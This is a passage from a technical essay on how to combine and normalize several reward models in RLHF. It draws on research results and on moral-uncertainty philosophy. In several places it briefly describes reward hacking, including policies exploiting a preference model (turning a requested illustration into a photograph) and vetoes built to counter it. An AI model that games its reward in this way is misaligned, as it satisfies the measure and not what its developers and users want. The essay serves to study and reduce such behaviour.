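In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemma model of the same size on a single reward and got a less favorable result for the log-sigmoid. When they used the sigmoid of the centered reward, without the logarithm, the model's length-corrected win rate against its starting point was 70.8 percent after one pass through the data. It was 67.0 percent with min-max scaling, 47.6 percent with the log-sigmoid, and close to zero with raw or standardized rewards.

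These differences may be due more to the strength of training than to the shape of the curve. Min-max scaling and standardization only shift and rescale the reward. With a single reward, this is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced reward hacking. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, compared policies at similar KL divergences.

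The logarithm matters more when rewards are added. If a response has a 50 percent chance of being good on each of two criteria, its probabilities sum to 1.00. If another has chances of 99 and 2 percent, the sum is 1.01. The sum of sigmoids therefore ranks the second response higher, although it is almost never good on both criteria.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

To train GPT-5 on safety-related prompts, OpenAI scored each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and used the product of the two scores as the reward (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A response with a severe safety violation gets 0 however helpful it is, and a safe but useless response gets close to 0. Helpfulness includes pointing the user to a safe alternative, so a good refusal can still score well.

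Multiplying scores, unlike adding them, requires each score to have a meaningful zero but doesn't require a common unit. Doubling every helpfulness score doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a constant to every helpfulness score can change the ranking. For example, a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety has a product of 0.45, which beats the 0.40 of a response that scores 0.5 and 0.8. Adding 0.5 to both helpfulness scores reverses the order, to 0.70 against 0.80. Comparisons alone can't supply a meaningful zero, such as "definite violation".

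In a controlled experiment, this training made responses to dual-use questions safer than refusal training did, and responses to harmless and malicious requests about as safe. The experiment compared whole training methods, so it doesn't show how a weighted sum would have done.

### Llama 2's switch

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's chat models were trained with two scores, one for safety and one for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. Training used the safety score if researchers had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A logit then reversed the sigmoid, and whitening put the results on a standard scale to keep training stable and balance the reward against the KL penalty.

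On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so about one in nine of the responses it flagged was safe, and it missed 45 percent of the unsafe ones. If the prompt is untagged, a missed response is scored only on helpfulness.

Small errors in the safety score matter near the threshold. For a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9, the logit is 2.2 if the safety score is 0.151 but −1.7 if it is 0.149.

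The switch can also rank a less safe response above a safer one. Suppose an untagged prompt has two responses. One has a safety score of 0.14, so its combined score is 0.14. The other is perfectly safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.05, so its combined score is 0.05 and it ranks lower. The rule still compares safety with helpfulness, using one response's safety score and the other's helpfulness score.

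### Rewards that count only on a condition

Lowering the weight of the length reward had little effect in the GDPO experiments. Liu and colleagues therefore prioritized correctness, the harder goal, by giving a mathematics answer the point for staying within 4,000 tokens only if the answer was correct.

If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point and the points are simply added, a long correct answer ties with a short wrong one. If only correct answers can earn the point for brevity, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2. This order holds for any positive weights or units because wrong answers get the lowest possible score on both rewards, so standardizing the rewards separately can't push a correct answer below a wrong one.

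The table shows GDPO's results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: untrained, plain, conditional | Too long: untrained, plain, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4%, 53.1%, 57.7% | 85.6%, 0.2%, 12.3% |
| AMC | 82.9%, 84.0%, 85.9% | 57.2%, 0.3%, 3.8% |
| Olympiad | 58.2%, 59.7%, 60.8% | 60.6%, 0.4%, 6.2% |
| MATH | 93.6%, 93.9%, 93.9% | 26.0%, 0.1%, 1.4% |
| Minerva | 49.8%, 53.8%, 53.4% | 41.8%, 0.1%, 1.0% |

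The condition raised accuracy on three benchmarks but made long answers more common. With ordinary GRPO, it helped only on AIME, where the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1 to 29.2 percent.

Rewarding brevity only in correct answers ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but the policy can still learn a less accurate way of answering. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a short correct answer earns 1 more, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If long reasoning is right 90 percent of the time and short reasoning 50 percent, long reasoning earns 0.9 on average and short reasoning earns 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the policy learns to be brief and less accurate. With a weight of 0.25 on length, short reasoning earns only 0.5 × 1.25 ≈ 0.63, less than long reasoning. The weight therefore still determines how much accuracy the policy will give up for brevity. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding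 that lowering the weight of the conditional reward steadily increased the share of long answers.

Making one reward conditional on another can also cause sudden jumps in the total. In the programming experiments, code earned the length reward only if it passed every test. With ten tests, passing a ninth adds 0.1, but passing the tenth can add 1.1 because the code then qualifies for the length reward.

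If every attempt fails, the conditional reward is zero for all of them, and the model learns nothing from it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this while still ranking every successful attempt above every failed one. Its software agent earns 1 for a patch that passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The agent's own model then compares the failed attempts with each other and adjusts their rewards by between −0.15 and 0.15. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, rose from 32.1 to 34.7 percent.

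### Vetoes

The same worry about trade-offs has led to vetoes in rubric-based training, where a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the points on easy ones. It therefore groups criteria so that they count only if all of them hold. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by zero if a response violates any of its rules against reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if one essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Scoring 0.49 instead of 0.51 on an essential criterion can thus reduce a response's reward to zero, and the reward doesn't show which of the policy's failed responses came closest to passing.

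*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) describes a system that combines a veto with a gate that depends on the prompt. The system penalizes unrequested additions to an image only if a classifier has labeled the prompt as strict. Someone who asks for an Impressionist country road, for example, probably won't mind a few added flowers. The trained model won 64.2 percent of comparisons with its starting point when the gate was used, and 60.5 percent when the penalty applied to every prompt.

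The veto deals with images that exploit the preference model, for instance by turning a requested illustration into a photograph. If a detector finds such an exploit, the image loses any preference reward above the batch average. Passing the detectors adds no reward, so the policy can't collect reward just by satisfying them. The veto led to a win rate of 63.5 percent, compared with 52.6 percent when passing the detectors added reward. But the version without detectors had reached 64.2 percent, so the veto mainly avoided the harm of adding the detectors as another reward. Each figure comes from a single training run.

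### What a threshold throws away

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information thresholds lose. A judge model scored each response on each criterion. The score was the log-odds of the judge answering "yes" when asked whether the response met the criterion. The table shows how often the average score over criteria put a whole group of responses in the right order, for two judges on one dataset.

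| What goes into the average | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| Yes or no | 31.4% | 62.8% |
| Sigmoid of the scores | 74.6% | 85.1% |
| Order within each criterion | 66.0% | 84.7% |
| Clipped scores | 77.2% | 85.4% |

Yes-or-no scores do badly largely because they produce many ties, which this measure counts as errors. The paper's own method, which produces the clipped scores, divides a group's scores into a low and a high cluster. It then sets any score below the low cluster's median, or above the high cluster's median, to that median. This limits the influence of any one extreme score but keeps the differences among scores between the two medians.

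Fan and colleagues also used the true labels to rescale each criterion so that responses meeting it averaged 1 and the others averaged 0. With the Mistral judge, this lowered the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, even though the normalization should have been ideal. When the judge barely separates responses that meet a criterion from those that don't, the rescaling divides by a small number, which enlarges the judge's errors.

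### Borda counting

The fourth row of that table covers rules that use only the order of the scores. The classic example is the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points across voters. It needs neither a common zero nor a common unit, because a strictly increasing transformation of any one model's scores leaves that model's order unchanged.

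The result of combining ranks depends on which alternatives are present. Suppose a helpfulness model ranks response A above B, a safety model ranks B above A, and a response gets one point from each model for every response ranked below it. A and B tie with one point each. Then add C, a slightly worse copy of A that both models rank just below A. A now gets 2 + 1 = 3 points and B gets 0 + 2 = 2, so A wins. Adding a slightly worse copy of B instead would make B win. If a policy writes many variations on one style, the best response in that style would therefore have an advantage.

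*InfAlign* (2024) uses a more stable set of alternatives for a single reward. It replaces a response's reward with its rank, scaled from 0 to 1, among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. Averaging these ranks over several reward models would be a Borda count in which each alternative is weighted by its probability under the reference policy. After computing the rank, *InfAlign* applies a further transformation suited to how the developer will later select responses.

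### Pooled preferences

Many developers use a Borda count without intending to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. It proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by their average chance of being preferred to another option, which is their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

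At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option must match the observed one, since otherwise raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of value from the mention and 20 percent gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 units. But the mention loses 80 percent of comparisons, so its learned reward is 1.39 points lower than the reward for omitting it.

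Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile. In effect, pooling converts each person's utilities into percentiles and averages them, a normalization that nobody chose. It gives less weight to strong feelings, which hurts the students who need the grant but also limits the influence of people with extreme views. If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, the Borda order usually matches the order by average utility. In general, though, no method can recover the order by average utility from such comparisons alone. Annotators also have a reason to misreport, because ranking a favorite's main rival last lowers the rival's Borda count.

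Pooling different objectives has the same effect. The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

| Training data and score | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
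| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean of a predicted distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, 1st percentile of that distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. A helpful but harmful response gets a wide distribution, so judging it by a low percentile penalizes it. It would be more direct to train a separate model for each of the two objectives and combine them, as Wang and colleagues do, but that requires knowing which objective each annotator was applying.

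### Theories that only rank

Some moral theories rank options without specifying how much better one is than another, so they have no variance or range to equalize. William MacAskill proposed treating such theories as voters in a Borda count and weighting each theory's points by the decision-maker's credence in it.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, raises two objections to the Borda count. First, it seems to give these theories a scale they don't have. If a theory ranks three options between A and B, the count treats A as four steps better than B, although the theory assigns no size to the difference. Second, the count depends on how one divides up the options, since splitting one option into several adds steps. MacAskill responds by giving the options a measure, as he does for variance normalization. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep irrelevant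 facts about the situation from affecting the result.

Tarsney prefers a rule based on pairwise contests, the McKelvey uncovered set. Option X covers option Y if X beats Y and does at least as well as Y against every other option. The rule permits any option that no other option covers. In the earlier example, A covers its slightly worse copy, and A and B are both permitted whether or not the copy is included. However, the rule can permit many options. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it permits all three. It also assigns no scores, so a developer would need a further rule to turn the permitted set into a reward for training a policy.

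## Comparing rewards by what they mean

Statistical normalization takes a reward function's unit from the spread of its own scores. The alternative is to use a unit that the functions already share, or to derive one from people's judgments. Reward models trained on the same preferences may already share a unit.

### Log-odds as a shared unit

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 2 means that about 88 of 100 annotators would choose it, and a gap of 0.2 means that about 55 would. The unit is called log-odds because the gap is the logarithm of the odds of that preference. In principle, every model fitted to the same comparisons uses this unit.

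Suppose one model scores response A 2 points above B, and another predicts a near tie, scoring B 0.2 points above A. The average gap is 0.9 in A's favor, which corresponds to a 71 percent chance that an annotator prefers A. If the two models' scores have standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, variance normalization turns the gaps into 1 and −1. The responses then tie, because the second model's slight preference counts as much as the first model's clear one.

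Small gaps tend to mark doubtful comparisons. *CAMEL* (2026) describes a model that judges which of two responses is better by producing one of two tokens, and it uses the difference between the tokens' log-probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence. This difference was mostly large when the verdict was correct and mostly small when it was wrong.

But log-odds are a shared unit only if the predicted odds are right. A network trained too long on a small dataset can become overconfident, and the gaps between its scores can keep growing after it has stopped learning. Another network, stopped earlier, may rank responses just as well with much smaller gaps. Averaging their raw scores would give the overconfident network more influence.

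*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reward gaps can vary between similarly accurate models. The study trained 60 reward models on the same set of about 100,000 pairs, using five training objectives. Some models learned from ordinary labels and others from soft labels, which give a probability that one response is better. The two groups' accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point, but the average gaps with soft labels were 78 to 93 percent as large as those with ordinary labels.

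How a developer collects comparisons can matter much more. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies data in which the preferred response is the best of N samples, and proves that reward gaps grow linearly with N. If the rejected response is a separate random sample from the same language model, the gap between two responses equals (N − 1) times the logarithm of the ratio of their percentile ranks. The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is then 1.8 points when N is 4 and 8.8 points when N is 16. Two developers with the same annotators could therefore have reward units that differ by a factor of five.

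### Temperature scaling

Developers can restore the shared unit by checking each model's predictions against comparisons it did not train on. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response a 70 percent chance of winning, that response wins 70 percent of the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that calibration describes groups of predictions, not individual ones.

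Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by a single temperature T, which doesn't change how the model ranks responses. The developer picks the T that makes the held-out preferences most probable.

Suppose model 1's gaps on the held-out pairs are all 3 points. That predicts 95 percent accuracy, but the model is right only 82 percent of the time. A gap of 1.5 would have predicted 82 percent, so its T is 2. Model 2's gaps are all 0.5, which predicts 62 percent accuracy, but it is right 73 percent of the time. A gap of 1 would have predicted 73 percent, so its T is 0.5. The table shows what happens on a new pair where the models disagree.

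| Scaling | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | A by 3 | B by 0.6 | A by 1.2 |
| Divided by T | A by 1.5 | B by 1.2 | A by 0.15 |
| Divided by the model's usual gap | A by 1 | B by 1.2 | B by 0.1 |

The statistical normalization in the last row reverses the result. After calibration, model 1's usual gap is 1.5 and model 2's is 1, because model 1 predicts people's choices better. Giving both models the same spread erases that difference. Calibration can also reverse the raw result. If model 2 scored B higher by 1 point instead of 0.6, B would win by 0.25 after calibration, while A would still win by 1 on the raw average.

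If a model has learned nothing and its gaps favor the rejected responses as much as the preferred ones, the best T is infinite and the model loses all influence. Variance normalization would instead scale its noise to match the other models' scores. A model that orders every held-out pair correctly has no best T, because shrinking T always improves the fit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* shows that a single mistake is enough to give a unique best value, as long as the scores have some predictive power.

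*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fits temperatures to the full distribution of annotators' answers on held-out comparisons. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, labeling A as the correct answer would push the model toward overconfidence. All members of an ensemble should also use the same held-out comparisons, because otherwise a model calibrated on careful annotators would still have larger gaps than one calibrated on hurried annotators.

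### How well calibrated reward models are

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by probability and averages the difference between predicted and actual win rates, giving fuller bins more weight. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four kinds of reward model that estimate their own uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble. For models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the error was below 10 percentage points on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. These conditions were favorable because the researchers had selected training settings with an error of at most 5 points on validation data.

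The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50 percent, and those further from 50 percent were slightly overconfident. *RewardUQ* also found diminishing returns from larger models on its main score, which it attributes to greater overconfidence. An ensemble that mixes model sizes therefore probably needs a separate temperature for each member.

*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, used Platt scaling to get the error below 3 points on pairs from RM-Bench. Platt scaling predicts a win with probability sigmoid(a × gap + b). When the order of the two responses is arbitrary, b should be zero, because swapping them must turn a 70 percent chance of winning into a 30 percent chance. The only parameter left is a, which is the inverse of the temperature T.

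*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* points out that one temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on some kinds of prompt and underconfident on others, and adds a temperature for each type of question with at least ten held-out examples. This restores some of the flexibility of narrow normalization, but the units still come from people's choices rather than from the spread of the scores.

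Isotonic regression is a more flexible method that can fit any nondecreasing step function from scores to success rates. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. It suits these models because each score should be a probability of success. It works less well on gaps between responses. Suppose it maps a gap of 1 to 0.5 and a gap of 2 to 2. If A is 1 point above B and B is 1 point above C, the two corrected gaps add up to 1, but the corrected gap between A and C is 2, so no set of scores for the three responses fits all three gaps.

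Temperature scaling cannot correct a probability of exactly 1, because the log-odds are infinite at any temperature. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested a system called Jev that rounds its probabilities to the nearest hundredth. In roughly 75 percent of Jev's answers, one option got a probability of 1.

Calibrating the gaps between scores doesn't give a single score a meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry score isn't the probability that a response is good, so a developer who wants a safety threshold needs a further calibration step. Taking the minimum across an ensemble still requires the models to share a zero point. Changing the temperature also can't improve a bad ranking. When *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings of many items with people's ratings, the average rank correlation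 was only 0.29, and the rankings differed considerably between models.

### Anchors between different values

Calibrating a helpfulness model and a safety model separately doesn't determine how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. One way to set that rate is to use an anchor, a choice where the same amount seems to be at stake on both scales.

MacAskill and colleagues give a moral example where the anchor is hard to dispute. Two forms of utilitarianism assign people the same value, but only the second also assigns value to animals. A world with 100 people and 800 animals is worth 100 under the first view and, if an animal counts half as much as a person, 500 under the second. The 100 people are worth 100 under both. Range normalization would shrink the second view's values until its best world was also worth 100, which would cut the value of the same 100 people to 20.

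Other anchors give different exchange rates depending on the case. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On a simple version, the value of a life is the square root of the years lived. Saving a 16-year-old who will live nine more years is worth √25 − √16 = 1 point, compared with 9 for a utilitarian who counts years. Saving a 64-year-old who will live nine more years is still worth 9 points to the utilitarian, but 0.54 to the prioritarian. One prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian points if the anchor is the teenager, and about 16.5 if it is the older person. Andrew Sepielli suggested using agreements of this kind as anchors, but withdrew the idea because of this inconsistency.

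A badly chosen anchor can give one theory nearly all the influence, as in the earlier comparison of average and total utilitarianism. Suppose a unit of average wellbeing is set equal to a unit of total wellbeing. Brian Hedden calculates that a person should then quadruple a population of 6 billion, even if doing so halves average happiness, unless her credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 12 billion.

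The same can happen with reward models. In the earlier bread recipe example, helpfulness favored response A by 3 points and safety favored B by 0.01. If a developer treated that choice as evenly balanced, a point of safety would be worth 300 points of helpfulness. On the overdose question, where safety favored B by 4 points, A would then have to lead by more than 1,200 points on helpfulness to win. This exchange rate was calculated from the 0.01 gap, which was probably noise. A usable anchor needs gaps on both scales that are large compared with the models' errors.

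But it can be reasonable for one theory to dominate. Suppose someone is unsure whether only existing people matter or future people matter too, and compares the two views by giving existing people the same value under both. MacAskill and colleagues, writing when there were about 7 billion people, put the expected number of future people in at least the tens of trillions. They accept that the second view then determines almost any decision that affects the long-term future. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It would have been absurd to conclude that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seems, just because it would otherwise dominate the calculation.

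The choice of anchor can change what one should do. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by lying. He is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism, on which saving the lives adds 10 points and lying subtracts 0.01. His remaining 1 percent is in a view on which no number of lives can justify a lie. If a life has the same value on both views, the lie is infinitely bad on the second view, and Doug must not tell it. If a lie is equally bad on both views, saving lives has almost no value on the second, and he should lie. MacAskill and colleagues find the first anchor more plausible but recommend splitting one's credence between the two. Even a small credence in the second anchor is then enough to permit the lie.

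### The value of a dollar

In the comments below *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a reader proposed making one dollar worth the same on every theory, an anchor that applies to many decisions at once. The value of a dollar concerns choices people actually face, while the range of a theory depends on extreme policies that nobody will follow. Armstrong objected that the value of a dollar reflects only local properties of a theory, so two nearly identical theories could get very different weights. The reader replied that most real decisions are local too.

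Theories that give little value to money are a problem for this proposal. If a dollar is worth a thousandth as much on one theory as on another, making the dollar's value equal on both multiplies the value of everything else on the first theory by a thousand. The reader suggested replacing money with a broad basket of resources, such as a small share of everything one owns.

The reader later noticed a sign error in the reasoning behind the proposal. A theory gains weight as it gets more of what it favors, but the reasoning had assumed that it loses weight, which would keep the theories in balance. Money usually has diminishing returns, so once a theory has received a lot of it, the next dollar is worth little according to that theory. Setting that dollar's value to 1 then scales up the value of everything else under the theory.

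Suppose, for example, that an agent divides $100 between two theories, and the value under each theory is the logarithm of the amount spent on it. The next dollar is worth 1 divided by that amount, so the theory's weight is proportional to what it already receives. With credences of 60 and 40 percent and an even split at the start, the agent moves to $60 and $40. If it kept the weights from the even split, it would stay there. If it recomputes the weights each round, it moves to $69 and $31, then $77 and $23, and after ten rounds the second theory gets less than $2. With equal credences, any starting split would stay the same, even $99 and $1. The reader concluded that the method still seemed sane for learning someone's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

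### Asking people for the exchange rate

A person can be unsure what matters and still know how to trade things off. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who doesn't know whether pleasure, achievement or both have value. But he is certain that if both do, the most achievement he could bring about is worth twice as much as the most pleasure he could. He can reasonably use the same rate to compare the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only achievement does. Range normalization would instead give the most achievement and the most pleasure equal value, against his judgment.

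For reward models, the equivalent is to ask annotators which response is better overall when the responses differ in both helpfulness and safety. If they split evenly between a response that is 3 points more helpful and one that is 1 point safer, a point of safety is worth 3 points of helpfulness. With many such choices, a developer can fit

p(A preferred overall) = sigmoid(w1 × helpfulness gap + w2 × safety gap)

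and use w1 and w2 as the weights. The units of the two models then no longer matter, because doubling every safety score would halve w2 and leave the combined score unchanged.

With three or more values, people's answers may be inconsistent. Suppose they treat a point of honesty as worth 2 points of safety, and a point of safety as worth 3 points of helpfulness. A point of honesty should then be worth 6 points of helpfulness. If they say 4, no fixed set of weights matches all their answers. The rates may also differ between kinds of prompt, so a developer should ask about choices on prompts like the ones the policy will receive.

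### Whether the comparisons exist

Some philosophers deny that different moral theories ever share a unit. MacAskill and colleagues count Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman among them, and perhaps Hedden. The most general argument is that a theory's ranking of options and gambles doesn't determine a unit, so if a theory is nothing more than that ranking, there is no fact about how its unit compares with another's. Gustafsson and Torpman have defended acting on the theory one finds most credible, which doesn't require comparing units.

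MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it's outrageous. They also argue that two theories can rank everything identically and still differ in how much is at stake. Suppose Sophie used to value her family's welfare above strangers', and now thinks everyone counts equally. She may have concluded that strangers matter as much as she thought her family did, or that her family matters only as much as she thought strangers did. She would rank all options in the same order either way, but more is at stake on the first view.

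They explain this with a universal scale, on which choice-worthiness is a real quantity, like mass. A world where everything had twice the mass would be a different world, even if all the proportions stayed the same. On this account, each theory comes in many versions with different stakes, and one has to use intuition and argument to judge how plausible each version is.

Doubling a reward model's scores changes its predictions, so held-out comparisons can show which version is right. But a moral theory prefers the same options and gambles when all its values are doubled, so its choices provide no data for fitting a temperature.

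Jacob Ross and Stefan Riedener think that facts about what a person should do when uncertain determine how moral theories compare, not the reverse. On a constructivist version of this view, the comparisons result from ideal deliberation about what to do and don't exist independently of it. This requires less metaphysics than a universal scale. MacAskill and colleagues object that how the theories compare determines what the person should do. If Kate thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she has a strong duty to give much of her money to people in extreme poverty, it seems right for her to give, but only because more seems to be at stake if the duty is real. For reward models, the constructivist view seems more natural, since it's hard to see what fact about how safety points compare with helpfulness points could exist before anyone had decided how to trade them off.

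Jennifer Carr proposes avoiding comparisons between theories by having a person divide her credence directly among hypotheses about how valuable each option is. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that this works once all the hypotheses use the same unit, but argues that putting them in the same unit is the original problem. If someone takes one value function from Peter Singer and another from the philosopher W. D. Ross, leaving out the theories behind them doesn't provide a way to convert between their units.

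The method can work when one person constructs all the hypotheses. In Aboodi's example, Inti is deciding whether to eat a fish. She is unsure whether animal suffering hardly matters or matters as much as human suffering. She rates both options under each assumption and keeps the frustration of missing the meal at −1 throughout.

| Assumption | Eat | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Animal suffering hardly matters | 1 | −1 |
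| It matters as much as human suffering | −6 | −1 |
| Average, with equal credence | −2.5 | −1 |

She should avoid the fish.

### Discarded and missing information

Normalizing Inti's ratings would discard her judgment that more is at stake if the fish's suffering matters. She rated eating 2 points better on the first assumption and 5 points worse on the second. Range or variance normalization would make these gaps equal, and the options would tie.

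Value functions from Singer and Ross come with no such judgment to discard. If their raw values were added, the result would depend on arbitrary choices of notation, whereas giving them equal influence is at least a deliberate choice. A developer combining a helpfulness model from one company with a safety model from another is in the same position if nobody can collect overall judgments that involve both qualities. Statistical normalization is also a reasonable fallback for models of a single quality when no held-out comparisons are available to calibrate them, though it assumes that the models are equally informative.

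Some ensembles need both approaches. When some moral theories share a unit and others don't, MacAskill and colleagues keep the comparable theories on their common scale and rescale them as a group. With five helpfulness models and five safety models, a developer could calibrate each model on held-out comparisons for helpfulness or safety, whichever it scores, average the scores within each group, and then rescale the two averages to have the same variance. If one helpfulness model has a standard deviation of 1.5 after calibration and another has 0.5, the first keeps three times the influence of the second. Standardizing all ten models separately would give these two equal influence, although the first is much better at predicting what people prefer.
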